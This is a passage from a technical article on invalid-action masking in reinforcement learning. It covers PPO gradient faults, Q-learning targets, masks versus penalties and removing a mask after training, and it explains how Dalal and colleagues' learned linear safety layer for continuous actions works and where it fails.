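- If $\hat{A} = -1$, the two terms are −0.75 and −0.8. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from a bad action.
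- If $\hat{A} = 1$, the terms are 0.75 and 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the agent does learn from a good action, but along the faulty gradient and at three quarters of the normal strength.

The initial ratio equals the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to allowed actions, so the fault grows with the share of forbidden actions. On Huang and Ontañón's largest map, only two of the 576 squares are valid when the agent chooses a unit. An untrained network that scores all squares equally would start with a ratio of about 0.0035 for that choice, and the agent would learn almost nothing from good actions either.

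The fix is to store the mask with each step and apply it whenever the program recomputes a probability. To test this, the builder can check before the first update that the ratio of the recomputed probability to the original is 1 for every step in a batch, apart from rounding. The test can still pass if the program computes both probabilities without the mask, so the builder should also check that the gradient with respect to each forbidden choice's score is zero.

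The same fault occurs in training language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one). Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, which amounts to a mask, and then update the model as if it had chosen from the whole vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large language model, warns that this mismatch destabilizes training. The model's developers store the mask during sampling and apply it again during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same remedy, setting the score of each excluded token to negative infinity, but its experiments avoid the problem by sampling from the full vocabulary.

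In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) took a nine-billion-parameter model that answered 78.7% of held-out mathematics problems correctly and trained it for ten more steps. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when the update ignored the mask and rose to 84.2% when the update applied it. Part of the gain may be recovery, because the starting model had already been through 20 steps of uncorrected training.

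They also tested weighting each token by the ratio of its unmasked to its masked probability, which usually corrects the mismatch when one policy collects data for another. In a smaller model, the weights left 98% of the unwanted effect in place, and four clipped PPO updates per batch made the effect about seven times as large. The weights fail because they only rescale the faulty update. In the four-action example, they multiply it by 0.75, which changes the update to the forbidden score from −0.25 to −0.19. The tokens left out of the sample in these experiments held only about 1% of the probability, but a game mask can exclude nearly all of it, so the mismatch in games can be much larger.

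### Entropy over the allowed actions

Many programs reward the policy for keeping its options open by adding a small multiple of its entropy to the objective. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly and zero when one action is certain. With a mask, the sum should run over the allowed actions only:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a \in A(s)} \pi'_\theta(a \mid s) \log \pi'_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In the four-action example this gives $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while the unmasked probabilities would give $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The difference matters because the entropy bonus has a gradient of its own. Zabounidis and colleagues show that, with a bonus of weight $\beta$, the expected change in an action's score is proportional to

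$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\hat{A}(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta H(s)\big]$$

Under the masked policy, the gradient of the entropy bonus with respect to a forbidden action's score is zero, because $\pi(a \mid s)$ is zero. If the program instead computes entropy from the unmasked scores, the bonus raises the score of any forbidden action that has become unlikely, and part of the training goes toward actions the agent will never take.

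The entropy of a masked policy is at most $\log |A(s)|$, which is 0.69 with two allowed actions and 3.91 with fifty. A falling curve in the training logs may therefore mean that the policy is becoming more certain, or only that the agent has reached states with fewer allowed actions. Dividing the entropy by $\log |A(s)|$ in states with at least two allowed actions distinguishes the two explanations.

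### Actions with several parts

A command in a strategy game may consist of a unit, an action type and a target. Huang and Ontañón's agent chose eight such components. Scoring every combination on their largest map would have required about three billion outputs, so the network scored the options for each component separately, which required just under 1,200. The agent sampled each component independently, so the log-probability of the whole action was the sum of the eight log-probabilities.

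Separate masks on independent components cannot exclude every illegal combination. Suppose a unit can move north or east, or attack an enemy to the west. The mask for the action type must allow both "move" and "attack", and the mask for the direction must allow north, east and west. These masks permit six combinations, but only three are legal. If all the scores are equal, the agent issues an illegal command half the time.

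Conditional masks solve this by letting each choice determine the next mask. The agent first samples the action type. If it draws "move", the direction mask allows north and east, and if it draws "attack", the mask allows only west. The probability of the whole action is then

$$\pi'(\text{type}, \text{direction} \mid s) = \pi'(\text{type} \mid s)\;\pi'(\text{direction} \mid s, \text{type})$$

Attacking west has probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and each of the two moves has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each factor is a masked softmax, so Huang and Ontañón's argument also applies to the product. The program has to store the direction mask it used, because a mask computed later for a different action type would make the PPO ratio wrong again.

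The mask for an earlier component has to account for later ones. "Attack" should be available only if there is at least one valid target, or the agent may choose it and then have no target to select. If an action type does not use a component, such as direction for "wait", the program should leave that component out of both the log-probability and the entropy. Otherwise it will train the network on a choice that had no effect.

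### Empty masks, infinities and undefined values

Training data can contain masks that forbid every choice, even when the agent always has an allowed action. This can happen in the direction mask for "wait", which needs no direction, in the final state of an episode, and in the blank steps that programs add to make episodes equally long. With such a mask, softmax returns either equal probabilities or undefined values.

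A single undefined value in a batch makes the average loss and its gradient undefined, and one update then makes every weight in the network undefined. All outputs become undefined at once, possibly long after the faulty mask was written. A finite $M$ prevents the undefined values but hides the empty mask. It is safer to check that each mask contains at least one 1 before applying softmax, and to exclude blank steps from the loss.

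Negative infinity also causes a problem in the entropy formula, because the term for a forbidden action should be zero but a computer evaluates $0 \times (-\infty)$ as undefined. The program can avoid this by replacing the logarithm with zero for forbidden actions before multiplying.

The size of $M$ matters too. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers only reach about 65,504, so $-10^8$ either becomes negative infinity or raises an error. A value too close to the normal scores leaves a non-negligible probability of choosing the forbidden action. Zabounidis and colleagues used −20 when measuring how a wrong mask would change the policy, because a probability of exactly zero would have made their KL divergence infinite. With three allowed actions scoring 1.0, a score of −20 gives the forbidden action a probability of about one in four billion. If the allowed scores fell to −18, the probability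 would be about 4%. A value like −20 is suitable for that measurement, but a filter needs a number far below any score the network can produce.

### Masking the choice and the target in Q-learning

Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action and has no separate policy network. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores with a random one. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) masks both kinds of choice by setting the value of each invalid action below that of every valid one and drawing random actions only from the valid set.

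The mask is also needed when the network learns. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards a target made of the reward and the value of the best action in the next state, $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the allowed actions in the next state have values of 2 and 3, and a forbidden action has a value of 9. The target should be 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the maximum runs over all actions, it is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so no experience corrects the 9, and later updates pass the error back to earlier states. As a result, the agent predicts returns much higher than those it receives, even though it takes only allowed actions.

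*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that the error can also change which allowed action the agent prefers. In the paper's example, the agent starts in a state where it can stay or move to a second state, earning 0.5 either way. Two actions lead back from the second state. One earns 1 but is available only with probability $p$, and the other earns 0 and is always available. An agent that computes values as if every action were available will always move. If the action worth 1 is never available, that agent averages 0.25 per step, while an agent that stays earns 0.5. Masking only the choice in the second state does not help, because the agent's mistake is moving there.

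In a program, the mask should set the values of forbidden actions to a large negative number or negative infinity, not zero. If the allowed actions have values of −3 and −5, a forbidden action with a value of 0 would have the maximum value. Reboul and colleagues do give invalid actions a reward of zero in their formal model, where such actions end the episode, but no reward in that model is negative. In a final state, the target is just the reward, and the program should select it directly because multiplying a masked maximum of negative infinity by zero gives an undefined value. Q-learning also reuses old steps, so each stored step must include the mask of the next state.

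*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) proves that a form of masked Q-learning converges when there are finitely many states and actions. Its mask puts weights on parts of the reward and forbids no actions. Keane and colleagues used it in the card game Coup to remove or reverse the reward for lying, but the agent could still lie. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to forbidden actions. Zabounidis and colleagues cite the paper as a convergence analysis of masking in value-based learning, which makes the theory of masked Q-learning seem more settled than it is.

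The central step of the proof does carry over. For any two tables of values $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and any allowed set with at least one action,

$$\Big|\max_{a \in A(s')} Q_1(s',a) - \max_{a \in A(s')} Q_2(s',a)\Big| \le \max_{a \in A(s')} \big|Q_1(s',a) - Q_2(s',a)\big|$$

Multiplying by a discount factor below 1 shrinks the difference between any two tables of values, so the expected updates move them towards each other and towards a single solution. This supports Boutilier and colleagues' conclusion that Q-learning is sound when the maximum covers only the available actions. This argument applies to tables that store a separate value for each state and action.

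The guarantee does not hold for a neural network, or any other function that shares weights between states. Chandak and colleagues constructed a small example in which an action has an estimated value of $\theta_2$ in one state and $2\theta_2$ in the next. All rewards are zero, there is no discounting, and the other action is unavailable in the next state, so the masked target is $2\theta_2$. If $\theta_2$ starts at −5 and the learning rate is 0.1, repeating this one update gives −5.5, then −6.05, and so on without limit. An unmasked target would settle at −4, which is stable but wrong, since the true value is 0. Ordinary Q-learning with shared weights can also diverge, so the example is no reason to leave the target unmasked. It does mean that even with correct masking, a builder should compare the predicted values with the returns the agent receives.

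## Masks compared with penalties, and what happens when the mask is removed

A penalty is easier to add than a mask, but it leaves the agent to learn the rules itself. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in 2020 on μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent controls a base and a worker in one corner of a map and has 200 steps to gather resources. It earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker delivers it to the base, so a return of 40 means 20 completed trips.

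The researchers trained each kind of agent with PPO for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds per map. Penalized agents lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The mask covered two of the eight parts of an action, the choice of unit and the choice of attack target. The researchers also tested the masked agents without their mask, and trained agents with the faulty variant that applies the mask when sampling actions but not when updating the policy. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

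| Method | 4×4 map | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Faulty mask | 59.6 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
| Mask in training, none in testing | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| No mask, no penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

### Why the penalized agents failed

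On the three larger maps, no penalized agent averaged more than 1 point. Masked agents earned their first reward within about 400 steps on every map, while penalized agents on the larger maps took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps and then did not improve.

The penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid choices. With almost every combination of penalty and map, the trained agents nearly stopped selecting unusable units, but they gathered almost nothing. Without a penalty, agents on the largest map selected an invalid square on 198 of the 200 steps.

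The size of the penalty explains part of this. On the smallest map, usually two of the 16 squares hold a unit the agent can command, so an untrained agent picks a wrong square about 175 times per episode. With a penalty of 1, it loses 175 points, far more than the point or two it might earn from an early delivery, while a penalty of 0.01 subtracts only 1.75 points. An agent can avoid either penalty by repeating any harmless valid command. Huang and Ontañón concluded that the largest penalty discouraged exploration.

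Some of the failures may have been due to too little training. Hou, Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million steps in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). With a penalty of 0.01, their agents earned more than 30 points on both the 4×4 and the 10×10 map, but still did poorly on the two larger ones. Penalties can also be unreliable. In the paper's public run log, *Drhou's workspace*, three of the four runs with a penalty of 0.1 on the smallest map ended at 40 points, and the other ended at zero.

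*Gym-μRTS* (2021) moved from gathering resources to full matches against opponents. It called masking one of two essential additions to PPO. The other was splitting each action into components.

More recent results show a much smaller gap where valid actions are less rare. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in the survival game Craftax, where typically five to eight of the 43 actions are valid. Invalid actions carry no penalty and only waste a step. Masking raised the final score from 26.9 to 30.4 with a simple network, from 36.7 to 38.3 with a recurrent one, and from 43.9 to 45.6 with the most complex one. In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game, the differences were below one point, and the most complex network scored slightly lower with the mask (18.9 against 19.2). A mask seems to matter most when a random choice is nearly always invalid and the training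 budget is small.

### How training suppresses actions the agent will need later

Shared weights can slow an unmasked agent for a large part of its training, even if it eventually catches up with a masked one. Early in training, an agent in Craftax is hardly ever on a staircase, so attempts to descend waste steps and training lowers the score of that action. The same weights produce the action's score in every state, so the score also drops for staircases the agent has not yet reached.

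Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound on this effect for policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features:

$$z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector of numbers describing the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. Let $s^*$ be an unvisited state in which $a$ is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

1. In every visited state, $a$ is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
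2. The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that $\phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\,\phi(s)] > 0$. The weight $c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|$ is the action's probability times the size of its advantage, so states where training pushes harder count for more.

The proof follows one update at a time. In a visited state, the expected change in the score of $a$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, which is negative if the action is worse than average. This moves $w_a$ against the features of the visited states. With learning rate $\eta$, the score of $a$ in $s^*$ therefore falls by

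$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\,\phi(s)]$$

Let $K$ be the sum of these decreases over all updates so far. The score changes across all $n$ actions add up to zero, because softmax can raise one action only at the expense of others. If all scores start equal, it follows that the denominator of the softmax never drops below its starting value. The probability of the useful action is then at most

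$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

With ten actions, the probability starts at 1 in 10 and falls to at most $e^{-5}/10$, or about 1 in 1,500, once $K$ reaches 5. An agent that reaches its first staircase at that point will probably walk past it.

The proof needs a stronger first condition, because the update suppresses an invalid action only if that action is worse than the policy's average. Suppose two valid actions are worth 1 and −10, the invalid action is worth 0, and all three are equally likely. The invalid action is worse than the best valid one, but the average is −3, so the invalid action has a positive advantage and the update raises its score. Early in training, an invalid action may be no worse than average if some valid actions are harmful and invalid ones do nothing.

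The bound is also exponential in $K$, which is not the same as the number of updates. Each $\kappa$ contains the action's remaining probability in the visited states, so the decreases shrink as training suppresses the action there. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of gradient steps, which would require $\kappa$ to stay roughly constant.

An entropy bonus is the usual way to keep action probabilities from becoming very small, but the paper calls it "reactive rather than preventive" because it provides no direct update in a state the agent has not visited. It opposes the suppression only after the agent has reached the state and the action's probability there has become small.

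None of this is proved for deep networks, whose features change during training, so the researchers measured the effect. In Craftax, the probability of descending from a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million steps. It stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million steps, until the agent had visited staircases often enough to relearn the action. In a five-room corridor from MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 1 in 11 to below 1 in 1,000. With a mask, both probabilities stayed at about 1 in 2 or higher.

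They also measured the correlation between the network's internal activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. In masked agents, it was between about 0.8 and 1. This makes the second condition plausible but does not test it exactly, because the correlation does not include the weights $c(s)$.

Agents without a mask mainly learned more slowly. In the corridor, agents with the most complex network needed 84% of the training steps to reach a return of 1.0 without a mask, compared with 63% with one, and both ended up close to the maximum.

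### Taking the mask away

A mask prevents suppression because an action's score receives no gradient in states where the action is forbidden. For the same reason, the network does not learn that the action is forbidden there.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), a paper on assigning jobs to machines, points out that training lowers the score of a valid action that turns out badly but leaves the score of an invalid action unchanged. In the earlier example, four actions all score 1.0 and the third is forbidden. If the agent draws the first action and receives a return of −1, a step of size 1 changes the scores to (0.33, 1.33, 1, 1.33). The forbidden action now ranks above an allowed one. This has no effect while the mask is in place, but without the mask the agent would choose the forbidden action 23% of the time.

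The effect of removing the mask from a trained agent varies widely between experiments. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return, and the researchers concluded that such agents can still produce useful behaviour. When the true mask was unavailable in Craftax, the return of Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents fell from as much as 45.6 to −0.9, which is the return for losing nine health points and achieving nothing. In the MiniHack corridor, a task simple enough for every method to solve with the mask, the return fell from at least 0.9 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

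The tasks account for some of this difference. In the resource-gathering task, the base never moves and the worker travels a short route, so the squares worth selecting are nearly the same throughout. A network that favours those squares will often choose correctly without having learned which choices are valid. Mistakes also do little harm, because nothing attacks the agent while it wastes steps. On the 16×16 map, the agents selected an unusable unit on about 166 of the 200 steps and still earned 17.3 points in the remaining 34 steps.

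In Craftax, by contrast, the right action changes with the agent's surroundings and possessions, and wasted steps can be fatal. Masked agents gave descending a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 even in states with no staircase. An agent that keeps trying to descend in those states stands still while monsters attack it.

However, the game cannot be the whole explanation. When Hou and colleagues removed the mask from correctly trained agents on Huang and Ontañón's task, the agents earned a little on the smallest map and nothing on the others. These agents had trained for twice as long as Huang and Ontañón's, which would have given the scores for forbidden actions more time to drift, but neither paper tested this. The four runs on the smallest map ranged from 1.8 to 15.6 points, so chance plays a large part. Since correct masked training does not directly train the scores for forbidden actions,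 a builder should treat any ability to cope without the mask as luck and measure it separately for each trained agent.

### Training an agent to work without its mask

Sometimes the mask really will be missing, for example on a robot that cannot sense the relevant facts in time. Hou and colleagues looked for an update that uses the mask during training and still produces a policy that can do without it. They compared three, all of which collect data with the mask on:

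- The *on-policy* update is the correct masked update, which trains the same masked policy that collects the data.
- The *off-policy* update uses the masked policy only to collect data and trains the unmasked one.
- The *composite* update is Huang and Ontañón's faulty variant under a new name.

The off-policy update divides an action's current unmasked probability by the masked probability with which the agent drew it. This mismatched PPO ratio causes trouble when training a masked policy, but here it helps shift probability from forbidden actions to allowed ones. Because the ratio starts below 1, PPO can raise an allowed action's probability further than usual after a good outcome, and some of that increase comes from the forbidden actions. After a bad outcome, clipping often blocks the update, so little probability returns to the forbidden actions.

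Hou and colleagues call the unclipped off-policy gradient unbiased, but this holds only if the data cover every action the trained policy might take, and a mask keeps forbidden actions out of the data. The method still worked well in their tests. It learned more slowly than the on-policy update at first but ended with the highest returns of the three on the 10×10 and 16×16 maps. *Drhou's workspace* gives the results of the individual runs on the smallest map after the researchers removed the mask.

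| Update used in training | Return in each of four runs | Steps with an unusable unit, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1.8, 3.0, 8.1, 15.6 | 164–195 |
| Composite | 1.1, 18.4, 33, 33 | 133–197 |
| Off-policy | 39.7, 39.9, 39.9, 40 | 27–30 |

The off-policy agents lost almost none of their return, but they still made an invalid choice on about one step in seven. This is acceptable in a game that ignores invalid choices, but it would not be if the mask were there to prevent damage.

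The composite runs in the log used no entropy bonus while the others did, so the table does not isolate the effect of the composite update. Hou and colleagues defend that update as a valid gradient that both improves the masked policy and lowers the probability of invalid actions. They proved that it differs from the correct gradient by a term equal to the advantage times a factor that depends only on the state. This term changes sign with the advantage, and with an accurate critic the advantages in any one state average zero, so the term has no consistent direction. Any lasting drop in the probability of invalid actions must then come from critic errors or details of PPO, which fits the wide spread between runs.

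Zabounidis and colleagues took a more direct route in 2026 and trained the network to predict which actions are valid. They kept the correct masked update and added one small output per action to the network's shared layers. Each output estimates the probability that its action is valid in the current state, and the true mask supplies the right answers during training. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{validity}}$$

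with $\lambda = 10$ in the main experiments. When the true mask is unavailable, the program allows every action whose estimated probability exceeds 0.5.

The best agent in Craftax, trained with errors weighted by their effect on the policy, scored 43.2 with its predicted mask. An agent with the same kind of network but no mask in training scored 43.9, so the method roughly matches unmasked training while avoiding its long period of suppression. With the true mask, the best agent scored 48.8, against 45.6 for the agent trained with masking alone. Learning about validity therefore seems to improve the policy itself, although the simple and recurrent networks showed no such gain. In the MiniHack corridor, agents scored between 0.9 and 1.0 with predicted masks, about as well as with true ones.

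The predictions were about 99% accurate. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the 43 actions, at least one entry in the mask would be wrong on about a third of steps. A predicted mask limits the agent to actions the network classifies as valid, so it can serve as a filter only where an occasional invalid action does no harm.

The method also needs the true mask during training, which can take too much computation to produce. Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where each action refines the design and checking it against the project's constraints may require extensive simulations. Practitioners often penalize invalid actions instead. The researchers argue that this wastes information, because it mixes a fixed fact about validity with a noisy reward. Once an action has been found invalid in a given state, the agent doesn't need to try it there again.

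In one model, a linear score of $d$ features determines whether an action is valid, and each attempt reveals the exact score. An agent that avoids every invalid action it could predict from earlier attempts makes at most $d$ invalid attempts, however many states there are.

The agent can also choose where to make its mistakes. In the model, an invalid action ends the episode, so testing a doubtful action at the start can lose the whole episode's reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can instead follow a route it knows to be valid, collect the reward along the way and test the action in the last state, where a mistake loses only one step's reward. Most environments reveal only whether an attempt worked, which is much less information than an exact score, so the limit of $d$ mistakes does not apply to them.

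## Correcting continuous actions with a learned linear constraint

Projecting a continuous action requires knowing how far it can go before it breaks a limit, and on many machines nobody can write that relation down as a rule. For example, an operator knows that the cold air must stay below a certain temperature, but not exactly which fan speeds will keep it there. The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 learns this relation from logged data and uses it for the projection.

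### Fitting the model to logged steps

The builder chooses a *safety signal*, a measurable quantity such as a temperature, and a limit $C$ that the signal must not exceed. If a distance must not become too small, the signal can be the negative of the distance. Each record in the log contains a state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The model predicts the signal one step ahead:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

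Here $c(s)$ is the current signal, and $g(s)$ is a vector that a small neural network computes from the state. Each component of $g(s)$ estimates how much the signal rises per unit of the corresponding component of the action. The prediction is a straight line in the action, but its slope can differ from state to state. Training chooses the network's weights to minimize the squared error over the log $D$:

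$$\sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \big(c(s') - c(s) - g(s)^\top a\big)^2$$

The log can mix actions from several operators and programs, because the fit uses single steps and does not depend on how the actions were chosen. Dalal and colleagues fitted one network per constraint before reinforcement learning began. Ten hidden neurons were enough in their tasks, and further training during reinforcement learning did not help.

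A low prediction error does not guarantee a good safety layer. When the researchers collected data by repeating one random action for a whole episode, the model predicted the signal more accurately than when they drew a new action at every step, but the safety layer performed worse. A likely reason is that repeated actions leave part of $g$ undetermined. If the log contains only the action $(1, 0)$ in some state, then $g = (1, 0.5)$ and $g = (1, -5)$ fit it equally well, even though they give the second component different effects. Logs from a plant have the same weakness if its operators always respond to a situation in the same way.

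### Finding the closest action under the limit

The layer looks for the action closest to the proposal $\tilde a$ that keeps the predicted signal within the limit:

$$\min_a \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

If the proposal already satisfies the constraint, it is the answer. Otherwise the closest allowed action lies on the boundary, where the predicted signal equals $C$. To find it, write the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

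$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C\big)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = \tilde a - \lambda\, g(s)$. The correction therefore runs along $g$, at right angles to the boundary. Substituting this into $c(s) + g(s)^\top a = C$ and solving for the multiplier gives

$$\lambda = \left[\frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \tilde a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]^+$$

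where $[x]^+$ means the larger of $x$ and zero, so that an allowed proposal stays unchanged. The code takes three lines:

```
excess = c + dot(g, a) - C
lam    = max(0, excess / dot(g, g))
a      = a - lam * g
```

Suppose the policy proposes (0.8, 0.6), the current signal is 0.5, $g = (1, 0.5)$ and the limit is 1.2. The predicted signal is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6, which is 0.4 too high. Dividing by $g^\top g = 1.25$ gives a multiplier of 0.32, and the executed action is

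$$(0.8,\ 0.6) - 0.32 \times (1,\ 0.5) = (0.48,\ 0.44)$$

The predicted signal is now 0.5 + 0.48 + 0.22 = 1.2, the limit. Most of the correction falls on the first component because it affects the signal twice as strongly as the second. Lowering the first component alone to 0.4 would also meet the limit, but it would move the action by 0.40 instead of 0.36.

Dalal and colleagues also tried a network that takes both the state and the action as input and can represent constraints of any shape. Without a linear constraint, there is no formula for the closest action that satisfies it, so the program has to search for that action by gradient descent at every step. The search worked, but it was slow and sensitive to its settings, and it could stop at an action that was not the closest.

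### Zero violations in four simulated tasks

The researchers tested the layer on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a moving target, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controls a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ends the episode. For each task, the researchers fitted the model to 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that updates the policy using the gradient of a learned critic.

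They compared the layer with plain DDPG and with reward shaping that penalized coming close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone and kept the best one for each task. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

With the safety layer, no episode ended in a violation in any of the four tasks, across ten random seeds per task. With reward shaping, a substantial share of episodes ended in violations at every margin width, and the best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern. The safety layer also gave the highest returns. It learned fastest in the ball tasks, although plain DDPG reached a reasonable return when the ball moved along a line. In the spaceship tasks, only the safety layer learned to reach the target, and reward shaping led to strongly negative returns.

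The layer's higher return is partly due to the rules of the tasks. A spaceship that touches a wall goes back to the start and loses its chance at the only reward, so an agent without the layer rarely reaches the target. The violation counts also exclude the random episodes used to collect the data, some of which could end at a boundary. On a real plant, existing logs would have to replace those episodes.

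In Dalal and colleagues' videos, the corrections become rarer as the spaceship learns to turn away from the walls by itself. *CALOS* (2026) measured a similar effect with a safety layer for quadrotors. With the layer switched off after training, the drones strayed sideways from two test paths by 0.04 to 0.07 metres on average, compared with about 0.16 metres for drones trained without it. This is encouraging, because masked agents often lose much of their return when the mask is missing. However, the figures measure tracking accuracy and do not show that the drones can do without the layer.

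### Inertia, drift and the need for slack

The model predicts one step ahead, which suits a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly. A thruster changes the spaceship's velocity first and its position later, so by the time the model predicts that the next position will cross the limit, braking may no longer prevent it. A craft that can decelerate at 1 unit/s² needs 0.045 units of distance to stop from a speed of 0.3 units/s, but 0.125 units from 0.5 units/s.

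Dalal and colleagues allowed for this by setting $C$ inside the true boundary. The gap was 0.05 in the spaceship tasks, where the corridor was 1 unit wide. In the ball tasks, the true region ran from 0 to 1 and the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9. The zero violations refer to the true boundary, so the ball could overshoot the layer's limit by up to 0.1 without counting as a violation. With the braking power in the example above, a gap of 0.05 would be enough at a speed of 0.3 but far too small at 0.5.

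If one step is too short a horizon for the action to have much effect on the next signal, $g$ is close to zero and the multiplier becomes very large. The computed action may then require many times the engine's maximum thrust. A program should take such a result to mean that no available action can meet the limit, and switch to a fallback.

A moving object also changes the signal when the agent does nothing. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the drift of the system and shows that, close to a boundary, it can push a constraint towards violation even with zero action. Dalal and colleagues' model has no drift term, so it predicts that the signal stays the same when $a = 0$. Fitting the model to random actions that average zero does not help, because the best fit leaves all of the drift as unexplained error.

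In the worked example, a drift of 0.1 would raise the next signal to 1.3 despite the correction. To account for this, the builder can add a second output $h(s)$ to the network and predict $c(s) + h(s) + g(s)^\top a$, which is still linear in the action. With $h = 0.1$, the multiplier rises to 0.4 and the executed action becomes (0.4, 0.4), which brings the signal back to 1.2.

With any form of model, the builder can measure how much slack it needs by comparing the predicted signal with the observed one at every step. Errors matter most on steps where the layer changed the action, because these steps lie near the limit, where a cautious operator's logs contain the least data.

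### When two limits apply at once

When there are several constraints, Dalal and colleagues compute a multiplier for each and apply only the largest. This gives the closest allowed action if at most one constraint is active, that is, has a positive multiplier in the exact solution. They argue that this is reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest. They also report that corners caused no trouble in their tasks.

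The assumption can fail even when the proposal breaks only one limit. Suppose the worked example has a second signal, also at 0.5, with $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ and a limit of 0.4. The proposal (0.8, 0.6) gives a predicted value of 0.3, which is within this limit, but the corrected action (0.48, 0.44) gives 0.46, which exceeds it. The formula misses the closest action that meets both limits, which is (0.5, 0.4). Bounds on the action are also constraints, so clipping the corrected action to the permitted range can undo part of the correction.

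One remedy is to merge signals, for example by modelling the distance to the nearer of two walls. In a rough test on the simplest task, Dalal and colleagues found this worked about as well as keeping the signals separate, but warned that merging more than a few would need care. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) combines several constraints into one smooth function that still has a closed-form solution. The general alternative is to run an optimization solver inside the policy network.

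### Later tests on harder robots

Two later studies from Carnegie Mellon University tested the layer outside its original tasks and found that it did not reliably prevent violations. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) combined the layer with PPO on eight Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple robot had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding danger zones or pillars. Averaged over five seeds, the cost per episode, which measures violations, was between 0.69 and 1.08 times that of plain PPO. It was slightly higher with the layer than without it in three of the eight tasks.

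The researchers blame the linear approximation and, more importantly, the fact that in some states no action could lower the signal. For one unsafe state, they mapped the effect of every combination of driving and turning. With a signal based on distance alone, every action made the signal worse. When they added the speed of approach, some actions improved it. Their own filter uses such a signal and tests candidate actions in a simulator, and it brought the cost to zero in all eight tasks.

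The signal they gave to the safety layer probably contributed to its poor result. They used the benchmark's cost, which is zero outside a danger zone and, for pillars, jumps to 1 on contact. A model fitted to this cost can indicate danger only at the edge, whereas the distances that Dalal and colleagues used change with every step.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared safe learning methods across many robots. They added the layer to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. The table shows results, averaged over two seeds, for reaching goals among eight danger zones.

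| Robot | Cost, plain TRPO | Cost, with layer | Reward, plain TRPO | Reward, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.7 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Point | 7.5 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Two-legged walker | 9.8 | 12.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Four-legged ant | 8.0 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

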